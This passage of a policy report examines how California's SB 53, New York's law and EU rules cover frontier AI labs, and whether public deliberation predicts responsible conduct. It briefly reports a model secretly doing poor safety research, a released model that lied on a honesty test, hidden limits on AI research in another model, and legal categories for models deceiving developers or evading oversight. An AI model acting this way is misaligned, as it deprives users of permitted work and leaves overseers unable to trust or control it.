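| What labs must tell officials | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and regular summaries of the risk from internal use | Serious incidents within 72 hours | The full framework and model reports, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
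| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires labs to publish a framework and follow it, so California's attorney general can take a company to court for breaking a promise that used to be voluntary. If a lab makes a significant change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Labs may leave out trade secrets and dangerous details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

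Regulators have had little time to enforce these rules. New York's law has not taken effect, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers only four months ago. In an early California dispute, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied with the law. If vague commitments are easier to defend in court, companies have a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

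Anthropic has faced a similar criticism. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, accused Anthropic of being the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Dario Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility and pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular and had argued for a stronger version. Even if both men are right, Anthropic's better-known policy may not be the one it is legally bound to follow.

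The US government's most forceful intervention of the year used export controls. The Future of Life Institute records that the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive ordering the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. SB 53, by contrast, mainly lets officials punish a lab for failing to publish, report or keep its word, and doesn't require permission before a release.

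### Which past decisions the laws would reach

The laws would have made the most difference to late safety reports. If SB 53 had been in force when Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, Google would probably have had to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk at once instead of weeks later. Calling the model "experimental" might not have exempted Google, because under SB 53 a developer deploys a model by making it available to third parties, unless it does so mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

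By the same definition, Anthropic probably deployed Claude Mythos Preview when it gave the model to its Glasswing partners, who were using it to secure their own software. Anthropic published a long system card that day anyway. SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to withhold the model from the public or to stop at any particular point.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is a harder case. SB 53 gives officials a reason to ask whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework when it released a model rated Critical. But the framework's standard for safeguards is so vague that a regulator would struggle to prove OpenAI had violated it.

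The Hugging Face break-in might not count as a reportable incident under California law. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The European code is broader and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a covered model. Under both, companies report to officials, and the public may not see the reports. California is due to begin publishing an anonymized annual summary of incidents in 2027.

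### Models and research that stay inside the lab

The laws are weakest on models that a lab uses but never releases. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, called only Model 2, that it had no plans to sell. The disclosure came in a risk report that Anthropic's own policy required. SB 53 would not have required a public report on OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1, because OpenAI never deployed it. Yet models inside a lab can do serious damage, as OpenAI's models did in July.

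California requires a lab to explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The lab must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of its assessments, normally every three months, but these summaries are exempt from public records requests. Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use, which suggests a company may be able to satisfy this part of the law by describing what it does without promising much.

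The EU's rules mostly apply once a company places a model on the market. They exempt earlier research and development, and they can also exclude a model that a company uses only internally. Under the code, companies should consider risks throughout a model's life, but a lab that never sells a model might never have to send the Commission a report on it. This leaves METR's inside access as the best check on such models, but only at labs that agree to it.

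Outsiders can check even less about unpublished research. None of these laws requires a lab to disclose that it has blocked a paper, rewritten its conclusions or cancelled a study. They would not have applied to Google's sensitive-topics review, DeepMind's six-month embargo or Meta's research on teenagers. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it does not cover social harms of the kind Sattizahn described. The laws also would not have governed how Microsoft and Anthropic disclosed the flaws they found in DNA screening and HAWK, because those flaws were in other people's systems. The public learned about the disputed research at Google and Meta through leaked messages, former employees and court filings.

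## Whether public deliberation predicts responsible conduct

Outsiders can check little of what happens inside a lab, so they often judge it by how it talks about risk. Some labs deliberate in public, discussing the dangers of their work and their reasons for publishing or withholding it. This predicts responsible conduct only if these labs then behave more responsibly than others, which even sincere and thoughtful discussion doesn't guarantee.

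### When a signal is worth believing

In game theory, a signal is anything observable that carries information about something hidden. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies this idea to AI companies and argues that a statement of ethical commitment signals ethical intent only if the companies that make such statements also tend to behave ethically. That depends partly on how easy the statement is to fake, and a company can easily write AI principles whether or not it intends to follow them.

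An expensive act is usually harder to fake, but it distinguishes responsible labs from irresponsible ones only if it costs the irresponsible ones more. Suppose a lab would gain $5 million in business if customers trusted it, and it could earn their trust by letting independent testers publish whatever they found. The testing might cost a lab with little to hide $1 million in staff time, and a lab with serious problems $10 million in staff time and lost sales. Only the first lab would agree, so customers could infer that it had little to hide. If the testing cost every lab $1 million, they would all agree, and customers could not tell them apart. In general, an act separates the two types of lab when *c*ᵣ < *B* < *c*ᵢ, where *B* is the value of being trusted, *c*ᵣ is the cost to a responsible lab and *c*ᵢ is the cost to an irresponsible one.

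*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper that Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote for CSET, describes four kinds of cost that can make a signal credible:

| Kind of cost | When the lab pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its word | Publicly promising to test its models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Building a large testing facility |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, for as long as it keeps the commitment | Accounting for how it uses its AI chips |
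| Reducible costs | At the start, though it may recover some of the money | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

Several of the labs' decisions fit these categories. Microsoft's endowment for managing its restricted protein data was a sunk cost, and the computing power OpenAI uses to monitor its models is an instalment cost. A safety framework ties a lab's hands only if breaking it would hurt the lab.

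Delaying a release can also be expensive. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the policy researcher Dean Ball argued that a lab has only a few months after a release before competition reduces its profits, so every week of delay uses up valuable time. To judge what a delay cost, outsiders need to know whether the lab could have released the model sooner, because a delay costs much less if the product isn't finished or the lab doesn't have enough chips to run it.

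### The disputed comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic

In *Decoding Intentions*, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared two attempts to signal responsibility. OpenAI published a system card on GPT-4's risks when it launched the model in March 2023. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product.

The three authors thought the system card was useful to researchers but less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. After that launch, competitors rushed to catch up, and Google created a "green lane" to speed up product reviews. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, they wrote that Anthropic, by contrast, had shown its willingness to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that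 ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged. They classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost.

Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. According to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*, chief executive Sam Altman reprimanded Toner and said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote in an email. Toner defended the paper as academic policy work.

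The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Toner then left the board. In an interview reported by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Toner said Altman had lied to other directors to try to remove her over the paper. But she said the board was already seriously discussing whether to fire him because he had withheld information for years. For example, she said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The Decoder reports that Altman called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative.

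In the email, Altman objected to the damage the paper might do, which doesn't show that the comparison was wrong. A better objection is that OpenAI meant ChatGPT to be a low-key research preview, so its rivals' reaction is weak evidence of what OpenAI intended. Anthropic's restraint is also hard to measure, because outsiders couldn't tell how much money Claude would have made or how ready it was.

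Even if the comparison was right in 2023, it may no longer be. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how governments could reassure rivals about powerful AI, and identifies two reasons a costly signal can stop being reliable. The sender's intentions may change, or it may gain so much power that what it once gave up becomes trivial compared with what it could now gain. Both problems could affect labs too. Anthropic gave up some early revenue when it was a small start-up, but that is weak evidence of how it will behave now that it has public shareholders and far more to lose by waiting. In 2026 it dropped its earlier promise to pause, but it also withheld Mythos Preview and delayed training its next model.

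### A worked example

A calculation with invented figures can show how much an observer should learn from talk and from costly acts. Suppose 50 of 100 labs are responsible. Suppose also that 80% of the responsible labs deliberate in public, compared with 60% of the others, and that 50% of the responsible labs take some costly step, such as cancelling a profitable release, compared with 10% of the others.

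| What an observer sees | Responsible labs | Other labs | Chance that the lab is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public deliberation | 40 | 30 | 40 ÷ 70, or about 57% |
| Silence | 10 | 20 | 10 ÷ 30, or about 33% |
| A costly act | 25 | 5 | 25 ÷ 30, or about 83% |
| No costly act | 25 | 45 | 25 ÷ 70, or about 36% |

Before seeing any evidence, the observer would put the chance that a given lab is responsible at 50%. Public deliberation raises this by only seven percentage points, while an act that requires sacrifice raises it by 33 points.

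The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence. If *R* means that a lab is responsible and *D* that it deliberates in public, then:

*P*(*R* | *D*) = *P*(*D* | *R*) × *P*(*R*) ÷ [*P*(*D* | *R*) × *P*(*R*) + *P*(*D* | not *R*) × *P*(not *R*)]

With these figures, that is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.57.

The result depends mainly on the ratio between the two groups' rates. Responsible labs are only 1.33 times as likely as the others to deliberate, but five times as likely to take the costly step. The step's cost affects the result only by discouraging irresponsible labs from taking it. If 80% of both groups deliberated, perhaps because irresponsible labs had learned that talking about risk impresses customers, the observer would learn nothing from seeing a lab deliberate. If 80% of irresponsible labs and 60% of responsible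 ones deliberated, seeing a lab deliberate would lower the chance that it was responsible to about 43%.

The starting probability also matters. If one lab in five were responsible, seeing a lab deliberate publicly would raise the probability that it is responsible from 20% to 25%, and seeing it make an expensive sacrifice would raise it to about 56%. An observer who already distrusted the industry could therefore reasonably doubt a lab even after such a sacrifice.

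Silence lowers the chance that a lab is responsible by 17 points, more than twice as much as public deliberation raises it, because silence is less common than deliberation in the example. But real labs sometimes have good reasons for silence, as DeepMind did when it discussed AlphaFold's misuse risks in private. If such caution meant that only 60% of responsible labs deliberated in public, the same share as other labs, silence would not change the chance.

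If deliberation and costly acts were independent within each group, seeing both would raise the chance to about 87%, only slightly higher than the costly act alone. But they aren't independent, because a lab that cancels a release usually explains why, so the explanation may add even less.

### The case for deliberating in public

In the example, a lab is either responsible or not. But public deliberation may make labs behave better, even if it reveals little about their character.

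Public deliberation could make responsible conduct more likely by creating promises that other people can enforce. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a model that had scored 71.9%. The rule didn't stop the release, but without it few people would have noticed that anything was wrong. Under California's SB 53, breaking a promise like this can also have legal consequences.

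A lab that publishes its reasoning can also find out that it is wrong, as Anthropic did when users objected to Claude Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research. Outside criticism is especially useful when the lab's own reviewers share its assumptions or answer to the people who want to launch.

Good practices can also spread, as when other developers followed OpenAI's example with GPT-2 and held back their own large models. Rosenstock suggests that leading companies could set norms for their competitors. This might help with the problem that a careful lab loses money if its rivals are careless, since each lab would have some evidence that the others were taking similar precautions.

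These benefits don't require the lab to be sincere. Outsiders can hold a company to a deadline it published purely for publicity, although a vague promise gives them little to enforce. This is a good reason to encourage public deliberation, even if it is weak evidence of good character.

### The case against relying on it

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for talk of ethics that improves a company's reputation without restricting what it does. Warnings about danger attract similar criticism. Where's Your Ed At's *AI's Brokenomics* accuses Anthropic's chief executive of selling models through "completely fantastical scaremongering". The accusation goes too far for Mythos Preview, given the results of independent tests, but even an irresponsible lab can benefit from issuing a true warning.

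A lab also chooses which parts of its reasoning to show. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI published the policy only after journalists revealed that it had very restrictive clauses against criticising the company, so someone who knew only about the publication would have given OpenAI too much credit. According to Hetzner, departing staff who broke such an agreement could lose their shares in OpenAI. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause should not have existed.

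Labs can be just as selective in disclosing which promises they withdraw. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of labs' safety frameworks with what the companies announced about the changes. When Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it explained that it was moving to "more realistic unilateral commitments". It did not mention that it had also removed a commitment about deleting model weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that xAI weakened a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and gave itself more discretion over other promises, without a clear justification. The paper suggests that companies publish a log of each change and the reason for it. This would take little effort and make selective disclosure harder.

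Labs that discuss their problems publicly also open themselves to more criticism. OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra had secretly done poor work on safety research drew criticism that a quieter lab with the same problem would have avoided. Companies may also respond to exposure by producing less evidence, as Sattizahn alleges Meta did. If observers count only the failures they can see, the most open lab may look like the worst one. Scorecards that award points for disclosure are instead biased in favor of open labs.

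The final objection is that the labs control too much of the process for their deliberation to be good evidence of responsible conduct. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that under voluntary commitments, labs define safety, test whether they have achieved it and interpret the results. It adds that when one lab lowers its standards, its competitors have an incentive to follow. Toner and another former OpenAI director, Tasha McCauley, reached a similar conclusion from their time on the board, writing that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Independent assessors and disclosure laws have since weakened this objection a little, but as of late 2026 labs do not routinely need an outside body's approval for a release.

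### The audit of the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of promises with later behaviour. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the US government, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting unreleased model weights. The researchers turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two people scored every company on every question. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

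The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Meta scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Companies did best where disclosure suited them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also a way to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had public arrangements for sharing information with the government, in both cases by giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average for that commitment was 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but this doesn't fit the individual scores it describes.)

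A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so these figures do not show that companies broke half their promises. A company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail, and some of the commitments made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

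Wang and colleagues also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. This gap is consistent with a public commitment to safety predicting better behaviour, but it may instead reflect company size. The audit measured documents, and the forum's members include the largest AI developers, which have more staff to write safety documents and more reason to publish them.

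### Studies of what companies say and research

*Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?* (Moreno and Aaronson, 2025) examined the websites and technical documents of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and questioned their chatbots. According to George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025), only Google and OpenAI mentioned responsible AI or something similar on their websites, and none of the four explained there how the idea affected the design of their chatbots or who was accountable for harm. Terms related to responsible AI made up 0.004% of the words in the technical documents of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek.

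The missing information about accountability is a more serious finding than the word count, because a technical report could describe a thorough test for dangerous behaviour without using any of the chosen terms. The chatbots also gave vague answers about fairness and democratic values, which the university took as a sign that these principles were not part of their training. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot is not a reliable source on how its developer trained it. A follow-up paper, *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026), gives some less cynical explanations for the gap, including that developers don't fully understand how their systems reach decisions and that responsibility is spread among many people.

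Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, traced OpenAI's language through 424 articles published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. They counted words and examined how the company used them. Only 16 articles, or 3.8%, contained "ethics" or a related word. In 2024 such words appeared seven times, while "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times and "risk" 386 times. The article with the most mentions of ethics announced a new compliance officer, whose previous job title had included the word. OpenAI also labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven used the word "ethics" in the text.

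OpenAI's research papers mentioned ethics more often, in 31 of 180. Two of the three papers that used the word most had co-authors from outside the company, and Wilfley and colleagues suggest that working with academics gives OpenAI more reason to discuss ethics explicitly. They conclude that the company has narrowed ethics to technical safety and compliance, leaving out justice, and call this ethics washing.

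The narrowing seems real, but the charge of ethics washing needs more evidence. A company that rarely mentions ethics isn't using that word much to improve its image, though it could be using "safety" the same way. OpenAI's vocabulary isn't enough to judge whether its safety work was any good. The three researchers call for studies that compare companies' statements with their technical practices.

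In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked at what labs chose to study. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Using an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. They then searched all the papers' titles and abstracts for words linked to risks that arise once a system is in use, such as misinformation, medical errors and manipulation.

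Only 4% of the companies' papers covered these high-risk subjects, compared with 6% of the universities'. After adjusting for shared authorship, the companies had published about eight papers on misinformation and six on topics such as persuasion and flattery. None dealt with addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them, even though it is the companies that have records of how people use their products. The researchers argue that commercial incentives help explain the gap, because a company that studies harm caused by its own product may create evidence for a lawsuit.

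The difference between 4% and 6% is small, and a keyword search will miss some relevant papers. Universities neglected these subjects almost as much, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, 16% against 12% for universities. More worryingly, companies may have done the research and kept it private, as school districts allege Meta did with its study of people who stopped using Facebook. Counting published papers can't show whether companies withheld such research or never did it.

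### Why none of these studies measures prediction

To test whether public deliberation predicts responsible conduct, researchers would have to record how openly each lab deliberated, then assess its later conduct from evidence other than the lab's own account. They would also need to compare these labs with labs that had not deliberated publicly.

None of the four studies tests whether public deliberation predicts responsible conduct. All the companies in the White House audit had made the commitments, so the audit can't show whether they behaved better than companies that hadn't. It also measured their conduct through their own documents, so a lab that publishes a lot would score well on both deliberation and conduct. Moreno and Aaronson studied four companies at a single point in time. Wilfley and colleagues studied one company's words, and Strauss and colleagues counted papers without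 measuring what the companies had said about their priorities.

There are also too few leading labs for a simple comparison. With six companies, a single scandal could reverse the result. Researchers could get more data by comparing individual model releases. For each one, they could record whether the lab had discussed a specific risk beforehand, and later check whether it published its tests on time, kept its promises and fixed the problems outsiders found. They would need to choose these measures before seeing the results, or they could unintentionally pick ones that favoured a lab they already trusted.

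The hardest part of testing this link would be finding failures at labs that disclose little. If a lab hides both its reasoning and its accidents, a study based on public information might class it as responsible. California's incident reports could help, because these labs have to file them too, but outside researchers won't be able to match the incidents in the state's anonymised summary to particular labs.
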